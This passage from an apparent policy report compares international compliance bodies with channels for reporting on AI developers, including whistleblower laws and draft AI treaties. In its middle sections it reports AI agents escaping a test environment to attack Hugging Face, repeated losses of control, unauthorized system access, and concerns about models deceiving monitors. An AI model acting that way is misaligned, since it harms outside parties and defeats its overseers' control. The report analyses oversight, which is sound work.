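That case is number 230, which suggests that the public has sent the committee about ten cases a year since 2004. Governments have sent hardly any. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarizes 98 selected cases, 96 from the public and two from states. At a meeting in the committee's early years, the secretariat reported that governments had made no submissions, and it had made no referrals itself (Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, 2005).

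Together with the unused challenge inspections, this is good evidence that governments rarely accuse each other, even when a treaty lets them. The pattern is more convincing because the two treaties have little else in common. An AI compliance body that could act only on complaints from states might receive very few.

The collection leaves out findings that only repeat earlier interpretations, so it can't show how often the public wins. Some cases have clearly had an effect. The EU changed its rules on access to justice in 2021 after critical findings, according to the legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg. But Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* reports five findings of non-compliance against the EU, with two cases still open. A 2015 complaint about EU state aid was still on the agenda when the parties met in November 2025.

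The parties vote on whether to endorse the committee's findings, and lawyers disagree about the legal effect of endorsement. Schneider and Andrusevych say endorsed findings have an "undisputed legally binding character". Barritt and Leino-Sandberg make the weaker claim that endorsement turns a finding into an agreed interpretation of the treaty. The weaker claim seems safer, because at the 2025 meeting the United Kingdom refused to endorse any of the findings and said that doing so would mean "constitutional upheaval". One finding, in a British case, was still unendorsed as of July 2026.

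Barritt and Leino-Sandberg also report that the EU nominated a European Commission official to the committee, then withdrew the candidate after campaign groups protested and the committee's chair threatened to resign. Governments can also weaken a busy monitor by underfunding it, without changing its formal powers. The convention's trust fund had only $20,000 left for 2026. EEB's *Aarhus Convention* (2026) describes the compliance committee as free for the public to use, but says that a lack of contributions is slowing the convention's work. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, has an interest in a well-funded committee, but its account is consistent with the fund's balance.

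The parties can also punish a state by suspending its rights under the convention. They did this to Belarus in 2021, after it closed an environmental group, and Belarus then left the convention. A separate official, the Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders, can now respond quickly when someone faces persecution for using the convention, but the post has the same funding problems.

### How much proof a finding needs

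UN bodies use several standards of proof, from weaker to stronger.

"Well-founded indications" are enough to begin an inquiry or, in Mexico's case, to refer the matter to the General Assembly. The Committee on Enforced Disappearances needed detailed and precise information from a reliable source suggesting that the events fell within its mandate, but it did not have to decide that they had happened.

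Most UN commissions of inquiry use "reasonable grounds to believe" as their standard of proof. According to guidance from the UN human rights office, this requires a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead an ordinarily careful person to believe that something happened. Lawyers usually place it below the "balance of probabilities" (more likely than not). Investigators for the chemical weapons organization used "reasonable grounds" in 2020 when they attributed attacks in Syria to the country's air force.

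"Clear and convincing evidence" is a much higher standard than a likely explanation. UN inspectors used the phrase in 2013 when they found that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had struck the Ghouta area near Damascus. Samples from the ground and from patients supported the finding. A criminal conviction usually requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but fact-finding bodies rarely aim for this because they do not impose prison sentences.

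Suppose a former employee claims that a company concealed a failed safety test. A detailed account with a date and a test name could be a well-founded indication. If a second employee independently confirmed the account and internal messages matched it, there might be reasonable grounds to believe the claim. The original test records, with proof that nobody had altered them, could make the evidence clear and convincing.

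The disability committee's inquiry rules set no standard of proof for its final findings, so a reader can't tell whether a finding is probably true or almost certainly true. A new body could easily avoid this by stating its standard in each report.

### The designs side by side

These cases do not show the effect of any one rule. The IAEA gained access to Natanz and the torture committee did not gain access to Egypt, but their procedures may not explain the difference. Iran faced intense pressure from powerful states, and a large enrichment plant is visible from space. Most Aarhus cases concern planning decisions and court costs, which governments find much less threatening than allegations of torture. Several regimes also keep rejected reports secret, so the known cases may be unusual. The comparison is more useful for finding possible designs and recurring problems than for predicting how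 well a design would work elsewhere.

| Regime | Who may report | Who decides to act | Does entry need consent? | What can follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability inquiry | Anyone | Expert committee | Yes | Recommendations and follow-up |
| Torture, women's and children's inquiries | Anyone | Expert committee | Yes | Recommendations and follow-up |
| Enforced disappearance | Anyone | Expert committee | Yes for a visit; a referral needs no visit | Recommendations, or referral to the General Assembly |
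| Nuclear safeguards | Anyone can inform, but nobody outside can require an inspection | IAEA staff, with the board in disputes | States agree to much of it in advance | A non-compliance finding and a report to the Security Council |
| Chemical challenge inspection | States parties only | The requesting state, unless the council blocks it | No | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures or referral to the UN |
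| Aarhus compliance | Any member of the public, or a party | Expert committee; the parties vote on its findings | Yes, but cases rest mainly on documents and hearings | Recommendations, a caution or suspension of treaty rights |

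## What whistleblowers and outside groups have reported about AI developers

No international body takes reports about AI developers, so people who suspect a developer of wrongdoing have mostly gone to journalists, state attorneys general and courts. Since November 2025 the European Union has also run a dedicated reporting channel. Whistleblower laws protect different groups of people, and some of the best-known reports would not have qualified under any of them.

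### Where people can take a report

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has one tool for whistleblowers and another for everyone else. The whistleblower tool is open to people "professionally connected" to a provider, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, as Pingen explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Through a secure inbox, the office can ask them follow-up questions and they can track their report's progress. The disability committee's rules give sources no right to track their reports.

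Any person or organization can use the complaints tool, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. That matters little to a campaign group that wants publicity, but a customer who found signs of a concealed incident and feared a lawsuit would have to trust the Commission with their name.

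AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warned early users of the whistleblower tool that EU law would not protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act until August 2026. That date has passed, so the EU's general whistleblower directive should now apply. It is much less clear how an engineer in San Francisco would enforce European employment rights against an American employer. AIWI suggests that American insiders may qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they would normally have to report a possible breach of securities law, such as a company misleading its investors.

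Article 90 of the AI Act also allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel's role resembles the disability committee's, except that the panel can only issue alerts and the Commission decides whether to investigate. The Act gives the public no right to petition the panel.

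California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility to this group, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer who maintains the computers and comes across a hidden test result is probably not covered. That engineer could still rely on California's general labor law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law, but not on SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

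SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public could seldom tell whether an incident meets these conditions.

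New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, relies on developers to report their own safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It appears to have no whistleblower section, so staff would have to depend on the state's general law on retaliation.

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, in the US Congress in May 2025. According to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*, it would protect people who report security vulnerabilities or specific threats to public health and safety, either to the government or inside the company. Someone fired for such a report could get their job back, along with legal costs and double back pay.

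| Channel | Who may report | About what | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act and harmful practices | AI Office | Anonymity; the EU directive since August 2026 |
| EU complaints tool | Any person or organization | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office | No anonymity |
| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel | Risk at EU level, or systemic-risk status | AI Office | Not relevant |
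| SB 53, staff | Employees who work on safety risks | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| SB 53, public | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | None specific to AI |
| RAISE Act | Developers | Safety incidents | New York State | General state law for staff |
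| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company staff | Security flaws, threats to public health and safety | Government or employer | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The first regular official counts should come from California, where, starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports they receive. The Commission's page on its whistleblower tool doesn't give the number of reports received. For now, the only way to judge reports about AI developers is to look at the ones that became public.

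### Exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from the promise.

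Few reports about an AI developer have been confirmed so clearly. It helped that OpenAI had given the same paperwork to many people, so a journalist could compare copies from several of them, and the company could hardly deny having written it. A hidden test result would be harder to confirm because it might exist only in one team's files.

On June 4, 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that its staff could use an anonymous integrity hotline and that members of its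 board sat on a safety committee. It also defended confidentiality as a way to keep its technology from malicious actors.

The signatories accepted part of that argument. They were willing to take concerns first to a confidential process, provided it reached the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Until such a process existed, they wanted to remain free to go public.

The TIME headline *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) makes a stronger claim than the employees' letter, which said that companies held a great deal of non-public information about risks and could not all "be relied upon to share it voluntarily". The letter described no particular incident, so an investigator would have had little to check apart from the confidentiality agreements. SB 53 now addresses part of the employees' complaint by allowing a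 covered employee to report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law.

### Promises checked against published documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Neither accusation required leaked information, because the law makes a company's published safety framework binding.

The February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

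According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said that substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts showed the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

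Outsiders can assess the wording, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The question of autonomy is harder for outsiders to assess because OpenAI relied partly on internal judgments that the Midas Project could not examine. California's attorney general could have demanded those judgments, but outsiders don't know whether he did, because his office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

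The September accusation was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework for complying with SB 53, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the safety documents for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations, each of which could cost OpenAI up to $1 million.

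OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to the evaluations it had published under an older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The Midas Project seems to be right on the facts, since anyone can check the documents for the tiers. OpenAI's best defense would be that it assigned tiers internally and had not promised to publish them. That defense is fairly weak, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks. No authority had announced a decision on either accusation by early December 2026.

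Both accusations are that a company broke rules it wrote itself. If a developer promised less, a watchdog would have fewer violations to find. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune.

### An attack that the victim noticed first

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in a blog post and said it needed to monitor its internal tests better.

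The first outsider to know about the attack was its victim, Hugging Face, rather than a whistleblower or campaign group. Its engineers could study the attack on their own servers, but they could not see which company's agents were responsible or how the agents had escaped. Most organizations have weaker security teams than Hugging Face and might not have noticed the attack.

State officials reacted quickly once the story was public. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states cited reports by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware in a letter asking OpenAI to preserve evidence. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. The disability committee has been much slower to open inquiries, although a subpoena is only an early step.

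By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that outsiders would have struggled to obtain. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems.

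He says he got little else, even with subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's blog post confirms the escape and the attack, but not the claim that the company knowingly ran an unsafe test. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) presents the charge that OpenAI "endangered the public" as an allegation.

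Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents reported in the press, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, a false report to Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. The news articles it cites attribute the last two to Anthropic's models.

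This is a reasonable way to begin a lawsuit, because a court can later order the companies to hand over documents. But the complaint adds little evidence beyond the articles in its footnotes. The attorney general's figure is stronger evidence because OpenAI gave it to an official who was investigating the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped run OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

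OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Korbak said the company told him in person, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email.

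In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about the company's Astra model. They say that Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported her mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. They also say that Korbak followed the company policies in force while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation.

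OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing anyone for being outspoken about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the fired employees agree that the dismissals happened and on what reason OpenAI gave. They disagree about the real motive, and neither side has published documents that would settle it. A company needs some rules on confidential information, and staff can break them with good intentions. OpenAI would have been easier to believe if it had given each person written reasons.

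California's SB 53 might not have helped the three former employees even if they are right. At least two of them probably met its definition of a covered employee, but the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR is a private organization, so talking to it would probably not be protected. The three also describe those conversations as ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

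They warn in their letter that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible, and they are in a position to have heard it, but they also have an interest in saying it. Another state has made a related charge. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit, filed in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT.

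### Huawei: an outside test and an anonymous insider

Outsiders can sometimes test a model directly. In July 2025 the research group HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Both companies had released their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. HonestAGI measured a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' weights, while correlations between similar models are usually below 0.7. It concluded that Huawei had probably not trained Pangu Pro from scratch.

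Huawei denied that it had built the model on another company's model, though it acknowledged using open-source code, which is common practice. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei then posted much more serious allegations. According to AIWI's summary, the author said that one team had repeatedly taken rivals' trained weights and had trained on dirty data to remove the traces.

The two reports support each other, but less than they seem to. The author wrote after HonestAGI had published its figure, so a hoaxer could have invented a story to fit it. A high correlation might also have an innocent explanation, such as similar designs or a poor choice of measure. But the author described teams, projects and later models that the test had not covered, and an investigator inside Huawei could check those details. There was no public investigation, so the case remains unresolved.

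HonestAGI could make its comparison only because the weights were public. Outside researchers cannot do the same with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because they can query those models but cannot see their weights.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Contracted evaluators get more access than other outside groups. They examine a developer with its agreement and under its conditions, much as the Committee's members visit an institution. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented example, and they show how much a judgment can depend on material the public never sees.

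Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The company published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

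Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read everything published would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves, so they could notice a troubling example but not learn how many others Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says the company's comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions.

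METR got much more access for its next assessment. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could look at the evidence and report their conclusions.

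The results came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the research itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

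So METR saw more evidence but could publish less of it. It was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where they are relying on trust, but not whether that trust is justified. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

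Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators reported that no redacted information was important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

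METR has criticized Anthropic's reports more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. But publishing criticism doesn't give METR a right of access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh review, METR could do little more than protest. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's officials have proposed independent monitors inside AI labs, which could give such access a legal basis.

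Cotra (2026) raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that evaluators may not yet have much to verify. Companies seldom make standardized claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An inspector can check whether a monitoring system was switched on, but whether it would catch a deceptive model still depends largely on expert judgment. Experts' mistakes are hard to correct when their evidence is secret.

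### What each kind of source can know

These cases involve different kinds of knowledge, and a source who is reliable on one point may have no way of knowing another.

| Source | Can often see | Usually cannot see | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Tests, messages and decisions in their own area | Other teams' work and the motives of senior managers | May have a grievance or only part of the story |
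| Contracted evaluators | Internal reports and, with deep access, systems and staff | Whatever the developer leaves out | Depend on the developer for access and may have to withhold evidence |
| Outside researchers | The behavior of released models, and their weights if public | Unreleased models, training and internal monitoring | A test result may have several explanations |
| Campaign groups | Published promises, safety documents, court papers and news | Most unpublished material, unless someone leaks it | Want a particular outcome and may repeat one another's sources |
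| Victims of an incident | The damage, and technical traces on their own systems | What happened inside the developer | May misidentify who was responsible |

Insiders can report a problem before it causes harm, which is their greatest advantage. They also risk the most, and an employer can often guess who reported a fact that few people knew. If only four engineers saw a failed test, anonymity will hardly protect the one who reports it.

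Campaign groups are most useful where a developer has made a specific public promise. The Midas Project could spot missing risk tiers from its own office, but it could not have learned about the more than 80 losses of control that way. The official who learned of them needed an investigation to do so.

A victim's evidence is unusually hard for a developer to dismiss, but it comes only after the damage is done, and only when the harm reaches property outside the developer's own. When agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, there was no outside victim to report it.

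### Reports that never became public

The known cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies. They mostly concern OpenAI, which may have had more problems than its competitors, or more talkative staff and more journalists watching it. Several involve English-speaking critics with lawyers or large audiences. A true report from a data-center contractor in another country might never have reached a newspaper.

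The complaint refers to more than 80 losses of control, but only a handful of OpenAI incidents are publicly known in any detail. The others may have been trivial, since the complaint does not define a loss of control or say how serious each one was. The advocacy groups' complaint cites press reports of thousands of events under investigation at several companies, a figure that is probably based on a broader definition. Neither figure shows how many people inside the companies knew about an incident and chose not to report it.

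A lack of public reports is sometimes harmless. In 2021 about three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns inside their companies, according to figures that AIWI quotes. If AI staff do the same, their concerns will be missing from the public record whether their managers fix the problem or threaten them.

An anonymous survey could help separate these possibilities by asking staff whether they had seen something worth reporting, whom they told and whether they trusted the official channels. Public campaigns are a weak substitute. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development. This shows that many will speak up together about general policy, but it is little evidence of whether one of them would report a manager for hiding a test.

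False reports are just as hard to count. None of the cases here ended with an official finding that the accuser was wrong, but few ended with any official finding. OpenAI may be right about GPT-5.3-Codex, in which case the Midas Project's February accusation was mistaken. California's first summaries may show how many reports arrived, but, as with requests for disability inquiries, a count alone would not show how many were true.

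## What draft AI agreements say about outside reports

Researchers have drafted agreements under which someone inside an AI project could report a violation to an international body. No state has adopted one, so the drafts provide no evidence of how their designs would perform.

The two most detailed drafts both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters call it illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version.

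Both drafts aim to stop work toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that could get around the limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many operations, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A numerical limit makes a source's task easier, because an engineer who knew the size of a training run would know whether it broke the rule. Under the disability convention, a campaign group has to argue that a school system's failings are "grave or systematic".

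### From a report to an inspection

Article X of each draft treats individuals with evidence as "a key source of information". It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information. They can report actual, attempted or planned violations, such as a hidden data center or a false declaration, and can remain anonymous.

Article X protects "individuals", so an analyst who works for a campaign group might qualify, but the group itself has no stated role. Under the disability convention, by contrast, organizations requested all four of the published inquiries.

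A report goes to a technical office called the Information Consolidation division, which also receives intelligence from member states. An Executive Council then considers the information and can ask for more, propose a challenge inspection or take no further action. The Council can act on the division's analysis as well as on a state's request, so a whistleblower's report could lead to an inspection without any government sponsoring it, which cannot happen under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

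The Council's members are governments, however, and they would decide whether the information was credible enough to act on. Neither draft defines "credible".

The drafts differ most on how many governments must agree to an inspection. The book's Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and a majority could approve an inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council starts with only the United States and China, and an inspection needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

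They justify this by arguing that decision-making has to reflect who leads in AI, and they expect both countries to insist on checking each other independently. That may be realistic about what the two governments would sign. But most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so inspectors responding to the most important reports would often need the accused government's consent to enter. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

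Once the Council approved an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove large numbers of chips, but it would not stop anyone from deleting files. Each state would face at most 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

The inspectors need the approval of both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection. The drafts don't explain who would give the second approval if a whistleblower prompted the inspection and no state had requested it, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of requests from states.

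### Protecting the source

Article X offers much stronger protection than the disability committee's rules. It prohibits retaliation by dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuit, visa cancellation or imprisonment, and it cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected report. It also protects relatives and close associates who help the source or are in danger because of the report. States must also offer asylum and safe travel. Retaliation violates the agreement itself, so the Council could respond with extra monitoring or a call for sanctions.

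Scher and colleagues added these provisions because nuclear safeguards lack them. They point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from government retaliation. They acknowledge that states may have to amend or supplement refugee law before AI whistleblowing clearly qualifies someone for asylum.

Article X protects people who provide "credible information" in good faith. One weakness is that an engineer who reports honestly can't know in advance whether officials will find her information credible. On a strict reading, she could lose her protection because her report contained too little evidence.

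The other weakness appears only in the version by Scher and colleagues, which requires the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The same article also requires the body to protect the identity of sources and reveal it only when strictly necessary. These duties conflict if an engineer reports a secret project run by either government, because that government would be entitled to read the report. Leaving out her name would help only if the other details didn't identify her.

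Both drafts mention "incentives" for whistleblowers, but Article X does not promise money. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of paying sources, but warn that others may see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

The drafts also provide for interviews with researchers, which could reveal information that nobody had volunteered. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also includes interviews in inspections of AI developers, alongside audits of documents and training records. In the book's draft, the international agency conducts the interviews. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China conduct them, and the researcher's home state may oversee them to prevent misconduct. This oversight might protect a researcher from improper pressure, but few people would accuse their own government in front of its representative.

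For these clauses, Scher and colleagues cite precedents from arms control, nuclear safeguards, the EU AI Act and refugee law. They also cite Cold War asylum programs, including a 1949 American law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. They do not cite any human rights inquiry procedure. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) also starts from nuclear safeguards. The focus on arms control is understandable, since the drafters expect governments to hide projects that their rivals would see as a mortal threat, and arms control has more experience with that problem. But the disability inquiries provide a record of how an international body handled reports from private groups, which the arms control precedents mostly lack.

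### A program built around private meetings

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, consider how an employee could speak safely when her government doesn't want her to. They propose making private meetings routine, because they assume that the state may film its AI workers and tamper with their computers, in which case encrypted messages would not be secure enough.

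The monitored country would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the monitor controls, perhaps near the developer's offices. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long meeting would not give a whistleblower away. Each employee could read what the developer had declared about her work, supervised by representatives of both sides who could not see her screen. She could then tell the monitor whether the declaration was true.

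This last step helps because insiders often see only part of a project. Suppose a developer declares that a team used 2,000 chips for a month, and an engineer on the team knows that it used 5,000. She may not know what the other 3,000 were for, or that anyone was hiding them, but she could still expose the false figure by comparing the declaration with her own experience.

The two sides would agree beforehand which questions the monitor could ask, so that the meetings could not be used to steal trade secrets. A developer might try to send the wrong people, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the publication records of those it sends and testing whether they know what their supposed jobs require. Size is a harder problem, because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees and the monitor could meet only some of them.

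The three proposals with a worked-out procedure compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who judges a report | What can follow | Reward | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A technical office, then a council of 15 states | Questions, or an inspection if a majority agrees | "Incentives", with no stated payment | No definition of "credible" |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical office, then a council that starts with the United States and China | Questions, or an inspection if all agree | "Incentives"; doubts about payment | Accused governments may see reports and block inspections |
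| Baker and colleagues | The monitoring side | Steps from a request for clarification to an emergency pause | Possible payment for confirmed reports | No fixed institution to run the program |

Other authors endorse whistleblowing in much less detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. In its 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check on AI developers. Its only sentence on the idea is about enabling employees to "credibly attest to their employers' claims". That wording would cover an employee who confirms a company's safety claim as well as one who disputes it. The board does not discuss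 who would receive such statements or who would decide whether to believe them.

### How much weight insiders can bear

The UN Scientific Advisory Board mostly emphasizes computing power. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a monitor can count, and one company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Ideas and data are far easier to copy and hide than chips.

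*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance program, mainly proposes verification through hardware, though AIWI notes that it also includes whistleblowing as a method. States would install narrow-purpose monitoring devices in data centers and build a jointly verified center to run checks without exposing secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says that better tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal what they want to protect. A human source, by contrast, may reveal far more than the monitor needs.

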